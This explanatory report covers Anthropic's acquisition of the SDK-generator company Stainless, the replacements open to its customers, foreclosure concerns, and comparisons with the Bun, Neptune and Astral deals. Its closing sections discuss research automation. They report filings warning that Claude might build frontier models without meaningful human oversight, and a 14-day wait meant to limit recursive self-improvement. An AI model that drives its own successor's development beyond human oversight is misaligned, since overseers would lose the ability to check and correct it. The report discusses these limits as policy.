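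A customer moving to another vendor gives that vendor its OpenAPI file and Stainless settings, checks the resulting libraries, and moves its release process. It then has to remove Stainless's app from GitHub, take over the automated release steps, and connect them to registries such as PyPI. Fern, another seller of SDK generators, says a typical migration takes one week. It also offers to put the old and new SDKs in the same package so that users can switch gradually.

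A new library may behave differently from the old one even if its method names match. Stainless treated methods named `list` as returning results in pages, even if the customer hadn't marked them that way. If the new generator doesn't do the same, a program that adds up 45 invoices might count only the first 20 and report no error. According to Fern, Stainless's libraries also retry failed requests twice, while Speakeasy's don't retry by default. After a switch to Speakeasy, a brief network fault that the old library handled would cause an error in the user's program.

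Fern drew that conclusion by comparing its SDK for Square, a payments company, with Speakeasy's SDK for Cloudinary, which manages images and video. Some of the other differences it reports may come from the two companies' settings or APIs.

The billing service could avoid depending on a vendor by running an open generator itself. OpenAPI Generator is the best established choice, but it has no counterpart to `stainless.yml`, so the company would have to recreate its names and paging.

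A newer project, stainful, reads `stainless.yml` directly and runs on the customer's own machine. Scalar found in September that it supported only Python, had fewer than a hundred GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) and published a list of its missing features. The billing service could try it for its Python library, but would need another tool for Go.

WorkOS, which sells login and user-management services to software companies, offers oagen, a program that converts an OpenAPI file into a consistent internal description of the API. The customer then writes an "emitter" for each language to turn that description into code. WorkOS's *Stainless alternatives* (2026) says the company maintains seven SDKs this way. Oagen makes little sense for the billing service, because writing and maintaining two emitters would be far more work than updating three methods by hand. WorkOS points companies that want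 a ready-made generator to Speakeasy or Fern.

### How the replacements compare

| Generator | Preserving the public surface | Control | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAPI Generator | Manual, using settings and templates | Community project, Apache 2.0 | Free |
| Speakeasy | Manual, using its own settings | Speakeasy, AGPL-3.0 or commercial | One SDK free up to 50 methods, otherwise by quote |
| Fern | Fern promises to reproduce it | Postman, Apache 2.0 generators | Python and TypeScript free up to 200 endpoints, otherwise by quote |
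| APIMatic | Manual, following a migration guide | APIMatic, hosted or on the customer's servers | $10 a month for one language and 20 endpoints, or $300 per language |
| Scalar | Imports most of `stainless.yml` | Scalar, closed source | One SDK with every plan, others from $150 a month |
| stainful | Reads `stainless.yml` | Open-source project, MIT licence | Free |
| oagen | Supported, but the customer writes the emitter | WorkOS, open source | Free |

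Most of this evidence comes from companies that want Stainless's former customers. Scalar supplied much of the information about its competitors, and WorkOS was promoting its own software. No independent party seems to have tested whether any of these generators can reproduce a Stainless library.

Of the commercial vendors, Scalar describes the most specific mechanism, an import that should preserve the names and grouping of most methods but can't carry over transforms or settings for Terraform and SQL. The company also has to check names that came from Stainless's generator rather than the settings file, such as `New` in Go. Fern says it will translate Stainless's annotations in an OpenAPI file, but Scalar said that, as of September, Fern hadn't described a way to reproduce existing method names automatically. The introductory page for *oagen* lists preserving an existing SDK's public API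 among the more advanced uses of *oagen*.

The published prices are only a rough guide. In April 2026, TMCnet (2026) carried a Speakeasy press release that put the entry price of both Stainless and Fern at $250 a month per SDK, and APIMatic's at $15 a month. By September, Scalar gave $10 for APIMatic and found no published rate for Fern's paid plan. At Stainless's $250 rate, two SDKs would have cost the billing service $500 a month. On the figures in the table, they would cost $600 a month on APIMatic's Basic plan, before its half-price offer for the first year. Scalar would charge $150 a month for the second SDK, plus any paid plan.

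Some replacements don't cover everything Stainless made. Speakeasy generates MCP servers that customers run themselves, while Scalar hosts MCP servers for its customers. APIMatic's migration page listed its MCP generator as "coming soon".

Two of Stainless's competitors had changed hands before Anthropic's purchase. Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs, joined forces with liblab, another SDK vendor, in November 2025 and bought Fern in January 2026. Postman kept both services open. Fern's generators are under the Apache 2.0 licence, so customers could keep running them if Postman closed the hosted service. That licence doesn't impose the conditions that the AGPL puts on Speakeasy's free version.

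Fern tells customers that Speakeasy has turned away from SDKs, and Speakeasy's recent blog posts give this some support. Of the 50 most recent posts listed in Plushcap's *Speakeasy Blog*, dated 22 July to 21 October 2026, only the Google announcement has a title about SDK tools. Most of the others are about controlling how companies' AI agents use tools and data. But Google's specification suggests that Speakeasy still has at least one very large customer for its SDK generator, which gives it a reason to maintain the software.

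### Did the purchase cut off Anthropic's rivals?

In competition law, foreclosure means denying competitors an input they need, or access to customers, so that they can't compete effectively. Anthropic is accused of doing this with the Stainless generator. No competition authority appears to have commented publicly on the purchase.

The accusation has a reasonable basis. Anthropic bought a supplier to OpenAI and Google, closed it to new projects the same day, and kept the generator for its own use. If either rival had planned to launch a new API that week with a Stainless SDK, it would have needed another way to produce the SDK. The purchase also removed an independent vendor from a small market where Postman already controlled two others. WorkOS argued that a company shouldn't rely on a vendor whose interests may conflict with its own to generate its SDKs, let alone on a competitor.

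But foreclosure works only if the input is hard to replace, and SDK generators aren't. Google introduced new libraries within about a month, and OpenAI kept releasing its own at roughly the previous year's pace. Speakeasy had already pointed out in an April press release that Stainless's generator required a connection to Stainless's servers, so competitors were using that weakness to win customers before the sale. SDKs are also a small part of what AI companies compete on. Developers care more about model quality and price, and they can call an API without an SDK if they have to.

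The way Anthropic closed the service also suggests it wasn't targeting rivals, since it could have dropped OpenAI and Google and kept hundreds of other paying customers. Anthropic may still have welcomed the inconvenience to its competitors.

OpenAI and Google would probably have left even if Stainless had stayed open. Stainless kept its customers' unpublished libraries in its own GitHub account, and Google's file links to a repository there named `gemini-next-gen-api-python`. After the purchase, neither rival would have wanted to send descriptions of unannounced features to a company owned by Anthropic, whatever Anthropic promised about confidentiality.

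The closure was probably harder on small companies with many endpoints and few engineers than on OpenAI or Google, which had more money and staff to deal with the change. The small companies had to choose a new vendor, check every method and repair their release process. Most of them don't compete with Anthropic, so their losses aren't foreclosure.

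## Anthropic's earlier purchase of Bun

Anthropic announced its purchase of Bun, another supplier of developer tools, on 2 December 2025, five and a half months before the Stainless acquisition. Bun's software runs Claude Code, and it stayed open to everyone, including Anthropic's competitors.

### What Bun does

JavaScript was originally a language for web browsers. To run anywhere else, a JavaScript program needs a runtime, which executes the code and gives it access to files and the network. Node.js is the best-known runtime, and Bun is a faster alternative. Bun also includes a package manager, which downloads the libraries a program uses; a test runner; and a bundler, which combines a program's many files into a few. Programmers often install these tools separately.

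Suppose the imaginary billing service writes its own command-line tool in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Bun can handle every stage of the work:

```
bun install                      # download the libraries
bun test                         # run the tests
bun run billing.ts               # run the tool
bun build billing.ts --compile   # pack it into one file
```

The last command puts the tool and a copy of Bun into one file that the billing service's customers can run without installing Bun or Node.js. Jarred Sumner, who started Bun in 2021, wrote in Bun's announcement of the sale that such files had turned out to be perfect for distributing command-line tools.

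Anthropic adopted Bun in July 2025 to distribute Claude Code, its command-line tool, according to Willison in *9 posts tagged "bun"*. Every copy of Claude Code distributed this way contains a copy of Bun, so, as Sumner put it, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." For example, a memory leak in Bun is also a memory leak in Claude Code.

### Why Anthropic bought it

When Anthropic announced the purchase, it also said that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November, six months after its general release. Run-rate revenue is what a product would earn in a year at its current rate, so Claude Code was bringing in about $83 million a month. Anthropic expected the purchase to make Claude Code faster and more stable.

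Bun had no revenue. It had raised $26 million from investors and still had enough money for more than four years, so Sumner didn't have to sell. Bun had planned to build a cloud hosting business eventually, but Sumner no longer wanted to do that while AI was changing programming so quickly. The Bun team had already spent several months prioritizing problems that the Claude Code team reported. Sumner talked to several of Anthropic's competitors before deciding that Anthropic was likely to win.

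Anthropic promised to keep Bun open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Neither company gave a price in its announcement.

### Claude Code's part in Anthropic's revenue

Claude Code has grown a lot since then. Its run rate passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to an interview in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, which called Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth.

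Anthropic's S-1 filing reports total revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The filing breaks revenue down mainly by how customers pay. In 2025, about $3.8 billion came from usage-based payments and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Customers can pay for Claude Code either way, so neither figure shows how much revenue came from it.

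Claude Code would have earned roughly 13% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about $625 million, at its February rate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. Claude Code's share may well have risen since.

Anthropic also earns money from programming outside Claude Code, because other companies build coding tools on Claude and pay to use it through the API. Willison guessed in December 2025 that these customers accounted for a large part of Anthropic's revenue outside Claude Code.

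Bun supports Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic sells directly, while Stainless's SDKs make it easier for other companies to build products on Claude, including coding tools that compete with Claude Code. Customers who pay by use brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so good SDKs matter to a large part of the business. Stainless's work on MCP servers and command-line tools could also help Claude Code, which is more useful if it can reach the services programmers use. But that benefit is less direct than Bun's, since Claude Code would still run without Stainless.

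### Bun's development since the sale

In May 2026, Sumner used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, the biggest change to Bun since the purchase. In Zig, programmers have to write instructions to release memory that a program no longer needs. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Rust handles most of this automatically and rejects many of the remaining mistakes before the program runs.

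*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 1,448 files, with up to 64 copies of the model running at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked that code for faults. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner works for Anthropic, and the post also advertises Claude, but it reports failures too. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. It also made some large improvements. In one test, Bun built the same project 2,000 times without restarting. Memory use ended at 6,745 MB in the old version and 609 MB in the new one.

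Outside users have confirmed some of this. Prisma, a database software company, tested a preview of the Rust version against two problems it had had in production. The old version leaked memory until the system shut it down, while the preview's memory use levelled off at about 118 MiB. The preview also recovered its database connections after a pause, which the old version had failed to do.

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026) checked this by searching the program file on his computer, and found the number of a Bun version that didn't yet have a stable release. The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, so Claude Code had the new version two months before most other users, although anyone could download the preview.

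The release also cut Claude Code's typical processor use from 5.8% to 2.5%, according to Bun (2026). But most of the new features, such as image processing, browser automation and better compatibility with Node.js, were for JavaScript programmers in general. Anthropic has so far kept its promise to develop Bun for everyone.

### How the two purchases compare

| | Bun | Stainless |
|---|---|---|
| Was it already a supplier to Anthropic? | Yes, for Claude Code | Yes, for all official SDKs |
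| Did rivals use it? | Yes, including the coding tools OpenCode and FactoryAI | Yes, including OpenAI and Google |
| Did the product stay available? | Yes, as free, open-source software | No, Anthropic closed it to new customers and began winding it down |
| Which Anthropic product gained most directly? | Claude Code | Claude Platform |

In both cases, Anthropic bought a company whose work it already knew well and relied on, which made the purchases less risky than buying an unfamiliar startup. The purchases also prevented competitors from buying these suppliers first, which was a real possibility for Bun, given Sumner's talks with other companies.

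The two products ended up so differently partly because Bun takes less extra work to keep open. Anthropic has to maintain Bun for Claude Code anyway, so publishing the code adds little work, and outside users help by finding bugs. Keeping Stainless open would have meant running a service for hundreds of other companies, which would have left the team less time for the Claude Platform.

OpenCode, which competes directly with Claude Code, was still using Bun in July 2026, seven months after the sale. The closure of Stainless therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more hostile to rivals since buying Bun.

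### Open-source code and hosted services after a sale

Anthropic couldn't have taken Bun away from its existing users. If it stopped publishing Bun, the billing service could keep using version 1.4 to build its command-line tool, and the MIT licence would let it fix faults in its own copy. Other users could also start a fork, a separate version of the project with its own developers. Stainless's customers couldn't do the same with its generator, because it ran only on Stainless's servers.

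But an open licence doesn't oblige Anthropic to publish future versions or to fix the faults that matter most to other users. Anthropic employs the Bun team, so it can decide which work comes first. A fork would need people who could maintain about 780,000 lines of Rust and respond quickly to security problems. The billing service couldn't do that alone, but a group of large companies could.

AI may be making forks more practical. The Rust translation showed that a skilled engineer with a strong model can do in days what used to take a team months. But Sumner knew the code thoroughly, had early access to Claude Fable 5, and could check the result with a test suite containing more than a million individual checks of the program's behaviour. An outside team would have the tests but might not know the code as well.

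If Sumner had built a hosting business as originally planned, Bun's customers might have had the same problem as Stainless's. The licence would have protected their use of the runtime, but not of a service that ran on Bun's own machines.

### OpenAI's purchases of Neptune and Astral

OpenAI did much the same with a hosted product months before Anthropic bought Stainless. In December 2025, the same week as the Bun deal, it agreed to buy Neptune, a Polish startup whose software helps researchers track the training of AI models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that OpenAI had used the software for more than a year and planned to keep it for itself, ending other customers' access. Bloomberg also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had paid less than $400 million in shares.

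Researchers use Neptune to compare training runs, for example to see which of a thousand versions of a model is learning fastest. OpenAI said it would build the software deep into its training systems. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its purchase of Stainless, another supplier whose product the buyer wanted mainly for its own use.

Neptune gave users of its hosted service three months to leave and published guides to moving their data elsewhere. It dealt separately with customers who ran the software on their own machines. The service shut down on 6 March 2026. After that, users could no longer log in or export their data, according to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*.

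Neptune's users stood to lose more than Stainless's, because a company that missed Neptune's deadline lost access to its past results, while a Stainless customer that did nothing still had working libraries. But Neptune announced a clear end date, and Stainless never publicly announced one.

OpenAI's plans for Astral are closer to what Anthropic did with Bun. Astral makes three open-source tools for Python: uv manages libraries, Ruff checks and formats code, and ty checks types. OpenAI (2026) announced on 19 March that it would buy the company, continue supporting the tools and bring the team into Codex, its coding agent. The purchase needed regulatory approval at the time, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that the deal has closed.

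Astral was also working on pyx, a paid cloud service for storing Python packages (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's promise of support covers only the open-source tools. If OpenAI closed pyx, pyx customers would have to move their packages elsewhere, but people could keep using uv.

Anthropic is therefore not the only company to buy a tool and keep it for itself, or to buy an open-source tool to improve a coding agent. It may make more such deals. Its prospectus lists acquisitions among the possible uses of the money from its share sale, although Financial Express reports that it had no agreement for a material acquisition when it filed.

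A sale can also lead a supplier to withdraw. OpenAI decided to stop supplying models to the code editor Cursor after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought it. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice its contract provided for. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Cursor's users faced losing OpenAI's models in 11 weeks, even though neither company was closing its product.

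## R&D World's case that Stainless and Karpathy serve one strategy

On 19 May 2026, the day after Anthropic announced the Stainless purchase, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said he was joining Anthropic. He had led the computer vision team behind Tesla's Autopilot, and his online lessons about AI have a large following. The trade magazine R&D World connected the two announcements the same day in *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026).

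### Buntz's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Karpathy's new team will use Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the large first training run that gives a model its general knowledge and abilities.
2. Stainless gives Anthropic the tools that let agents reach other systems.
3. Those tools are a bottleneck for everyone who builds agents, and Anthropic now controls it.
4. Together, the hire and the purchase amount to a "two-front move". Anthropic improves its model on one front. On the other, it improves the model's connections and takes a popular tool away from competitors.

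In Buntz's account, Karpathy handles research automation and Stainless handles outside connections. Buntz doesn't claim that Stainless's software will help run experiments. He links the two through Karpathy's idea of "Software 3.0". Software 1.0 is Karpathy's term for instructions that programmers write themselves, and Software 2.0 is his term for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from their training data. In Software 3.0, a person tells an AI agent what to achieve, and the agent works out the steps and uses other programs to carry them out.

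Such an agent needs both a capable model and good connections. If someone at the imaginary billing service asks an agent to chase late payers, the agent has to understand the request and reach the invoices. Karpathy's work would help with the model and Stainless's with the connections, which is why Buntz describes the purchase as serving another part of "the same vision".

This is a fair description of what agents need, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic made its decisions. The vision is Karpathy's, and Anthropic was in advanced talks with Stainless before he announced his move. Neither company's announcement suggests that he had a say in the purchase. Anthropic had also been working on connections for AI models since at least November 2024, when it released MCP.

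### What Anthropic hired Karpathy to do

Buntz's first premise is well supported. Anthropic told reporters that Karpathy would join its pretraining team and help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*.

Karpathy had already tried this on a small scale. Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, describes his autoresearch project, in which an AI agent adjusted the training of nanochat, his small language model, for about two days. The agent worked through roughly 700 changes without help. About 20 of them lowered the validation loss, a measure of the model's errors on text it hasn't trained on. Karpathy had done this kind of tuning by hand for two decades. He expected every leading AI company to adopt the method, with agents testing ideas on small models and moving the most promising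 ones to larger models.

Alberto thinks the gains could compound. If each generation of Claude made the next training run 10% more efficient, efficiency would rise by 61% over five generations, or by 28% if each gain were 5%. This assumes that improvements don't get harder to find and that changes that help a small model also help a large one, but Karpathy's 20 improvements can't show whether either is true.

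Anthropic was interested in research automation before Karpathy arrived. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published 11 days before the Stainless deal, reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

### Is Stainless a bottleneck?

The second premise is also sound, since Stainless made tools for connecting agents to APIs, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for the purchase. The third is much weaker, because Stainless would be a bottleneck only if most agents needed something that few other suppliers could provide.

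Buntz cites MCP's popularity as evidence, but the download and server counts he gives for March 2026 date from December 2025 and cover the whole protocol. A popular open standard also tends to attract more suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to become a bottleneck.

MCP was open source from its release in 2024, although Buntz writes that Anthropic open-sourced it later. Anthropic had already handed it to the Linux Foundation by May 2026.

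Stainless also wasn't the only company selling generators. Writing the day after the purchase, Buntz couldn't have known that Google would soon switch to Speakeasy, but he could have mentioned that alternatives existed.

Owning a generator also doesn't let Anthropic decide what agents may do with other companies' APIs, and setting those permissions is often the harder part of connecting agents to APIs. daily.dev's *Anthropic acquires Stainless to strengthen Claude's developer tooling*, which summarises an InfoWorld article, warns that companies that generate servers quickly may end up with more API connections than they can track and with weak security controls.

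Anthropic gained a team with unusual experience of what makes an API easy for a model to use. That could give it an advantage by making Claude better at using outside services, but competitors can hire people and learn the same lessons.

### How Stainless's tools could help research agents

There is a possible link between the two events that Buntz doesn't draw. Stainless's tools could connect agents to Anthropic's own research systems.

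Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find the best learning rate for a small model. This setting controls how much the model changes in response to each batch of training data. The agent has to start several training jobs and compare the results. If the computers that run the jobs have an internal API, a generator could turn its specification into an SDK, and the agent could write a program like this:

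```
jobs = []
for rate in [0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001]:
    jobs.append(cluster.jobs.create(model="small", learning_rate=rate))

for job in jobs:
    result = cluster.jobs.wait(job.id)
    print(job.learning_rate, result.loss)
```

The program starts three jobs, waits for each to finish and prints its loss. The cluster would have to check the idempotency keys described earlier to keep a retry from starting an expensive job twice.

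An MCP server could offer the same operations to an agent that has no terminal. Stainless's code mode would be especially useful for reading experiment logs. If an agent ran 700 experiments and each log took up 2,000 tokens, the logs would total 1.4 million tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold. With code mode, the agent could write a program that reads every log and returns only the 20 best results.

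Anthropic hasn't announced any such use. It didn't mention research automation in its statement about the purchase, and Axios didn't mention Stainless in its report on the hire. By contrast, when OpenAI bought Neptune, whose software tracks training runs, it said it would build the product into its training systems.

Research agents can also work without Stainless. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. An engineer gave Claude little more than some written context and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude identified an obscure debugging setting, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Claude needed access to the cluster to do this, but an agent with a terminal can get that access through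 ordinary command-line programs.

Stainless also specialised in a different problem, maintaining public libraries in many programming languages. A research group may need only one language, and it can change its own code when a method's name changes. Rattray once advised a developer with internal libraries to stay with the free OpenAPI Generator. Stainless's engineers could still build good research tools, but Anthropic wouldn't have needed to buy an SDK company for that.

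### One plan or two events?

The announcements came a day apart, but this is only weak evidence for Buntz's claim of a common plan, because Anthropic was growing so fast that such coincidences were likely. It had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). That is a net gain of almost seven people a day, so any acquisition would have fallen close to somebody's first day. Researchers as famous as Karpathy join far less often, so the timing is slightly stronger evidence than it would be for an ordinary hire.

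Karpathy and Stainless also joined different parts of Anthropic. Karpathy went to the pretraining team under Nicholas Joseph, while Stainless went to the group that builds the Claude Platform. They could still serve one strategy, since large companies often divide a strategy between departments, but showing this would take evidence that the two departments are working together, and Buntz offers none.

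Other commentators explained the events separately. Alberto attributed the hire entirely to research automation and didn't mention Stainless, though he was writing a quick post about breaking news and may not have considered the purchase. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic acquires SDK tooling startup Stainless for over $300M* emphasised that competitors would lose a service they used to build connections for agents. The analysts in daily.dev's summary saw the purchase as part of a wider shift towards AI companies competing on developer tools and agent connections as well as model quality.

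### Other reasons to buy Stainless

Anthropic may have wanted to secure a supplier. All its official SDKs came from Stainless, a small company. If a competitor such as OpenAI had bought Stainless and closed it, Anthropic would have had to replace the generator it used for seven languages and a command-line tool. That was a good reason to protect its access, but it doesn't fully explain paying a reported $300 million or more for the company. Anthropic could have tried to license the generator and run its own copy, or moved to another vendor as Google did.

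Anthropic may also have wanted Stainless's employees. This would fit the closure of the hosted products and the team's move to the Claude Platform, and Anthropic already knew the quality of the team's work. The reported price comes to about $3.6 million per employee, based on the only available headcount, a rough figure of 83. That's a lot to pay for a hire, but Anthropic's revenue over the year to September was $6.6 million per employee.

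The third possibility is that Anthropic bought Stainless to keep it from rivals. In that case it paid a high price for a small effect, because OpenAI and Google carried on without much visible trouble. Anthropic would also have had reason to close the service if it only wanted the team's full attention.

The most likely explanation combines the first two. Anthropic wanted an experienced team to connect Claude to more tools, and it got permanent control of the software behind its SDKs. This explanation fits Buntz's second premise but doesn't require his third or fourth.

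His conclusion is still loosely true. Both Karpathy and Stainless help Anthropic make Claude better at doing things. So do Bun, which runs Claude Code, and most of the company's other investments. A strategy that broad doesn't explain why Anthropic made these two moves in the same week.

### What the S-1 added about "closing the loop"

In its October prospectus, Anthropic described research automation to investors in much more detail than anyone had in May. Infobae reported that the company used the phrase "closing the loop" for a process in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Claude takes part in experiments, prepares training data, runs automated evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code.

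Anthropic credits this process with improving its "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources. For example, if an advance doubled efficiency, a training run that once needed 10,000 chips would need only 5,000 to finish in the same time.

This supports Buntz's claim that Anthropic was betting on the loop to compete with companies that had more computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI on the site thezvi, interpreted the filing to mean that the loop is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. His interpretation goes further than the passages quoted in the press. Anthropic isn't relying on efficiency alone. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

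Anthropic changed what it meant by the phrase between June and October. A timeline in its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts "closing the loop" in an unspecified future year, when agents might be able to build and train models themselves. The October prospectus uses the phrase for work that Claude was already doing with people in charge. Claude had not begun to build its own successors over the summer.

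Two other reports help show how far the automation had gone. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covered an estimate Anthropic released in September. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* covered the amended prospectus.

| Measure | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | May 2026 | 80% | The Next Web |
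| Share of code contributions written by Claude | September 2026 | More than 90% | Business Standard |
| Code shipped per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | Mid-2026 | 8 times as much | Anthropic |
| Code contributed per engineer, compared with 2024 | July–September 2026 | More than 45 times as much | Business Standard |
| Research staff's median estimate of their output, compared with working without AI | First half of 2026 | About 4 times as much | The Next Web |
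| Share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | Reported in September 2026 | 26% | Campbell |

The 90% figure is easy to misread because, as Infobae points out, the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a large set of changes. It also doesn't specify how much of Claude's code goes into use without human corrections. It is therefore unclear how Anthropic counts the output of a conventional generator such as Stainless's.

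The two figures from the prospectus are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code by volume, the remaining 10% would still be 4.5 times the company's entire 2024 output per engineer. Yet Anthropic says its engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing Claude's work. So either Claude's share by volume is well above 90%, or the two figures measure different things.

More code also doesn't necessarily mean a proportional increase in research speed. Staff estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold, and Claude led only about a quarter of research and development work even when it was writing nearly all the code. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits from showing that it works.

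In April 2026, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock pay, for the first time. Business Standard reports that the value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The April milestone came before Karpathy joined and before Anthropic bought Stainless, so neither was necessary to start the loop.

The prospectus does suggest that Stainless could contribute indirectly. Anthropic's staff use Claude throughout the company, so researchers may also benefit if the Stainless team makes it easier for customers to connect Claude to their systems. But neither Infobae nor Business Standard mentions Stainless in its account of what Anthropic wrote about research automation.

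Anthropic also warned investors that the loop could be dangerous because models might improve faster than the company could develop and test safeguards, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. In the amended filing of 2 November, covered in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic added that it could soon reach "dramatically accelerated" progress as defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing the risks of more capable models. It said it might notice the acceleration only afterwards because its measurements lag behind events. Even if it became technically possible for Claude to design and build frontier models without meaningful human oversight, Anthropic didn't expect to be able to allow this safely.

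### The 14-day wait

At the end of November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One was a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

Anthropic is trying a short version of this limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei wants the law to require every leading AI company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let regulators extend the wait. He compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

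If a new Claude finished training on 1 March, Karpathy's team could begin using it for pretraining research on 15 March. Until then, the team could keep using the previous model, so the wait would delay only the new model's added benefit. A wait of 60 to 90 days would matter more. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If frontier models finished training at similar intervals, the next model would often be trained before researchers could use the last one.

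Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research. This distinction is difficult to draw for research tools. An agent could use the same SDK to start a training job that tests a safeguard or one that tests a faster training method, and the requests might look almost identical. Anthropic would have to judge the purpose of each experiment, and a single experiment can serve both purposes.

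Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches notes that the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The delay and the 14-day wait apply directly to the part of the company that Karpathy joined, but not to the work of connecting Claude to customers' tools. Anthropic released its latest group of MCP features six days before Amodei's essay.
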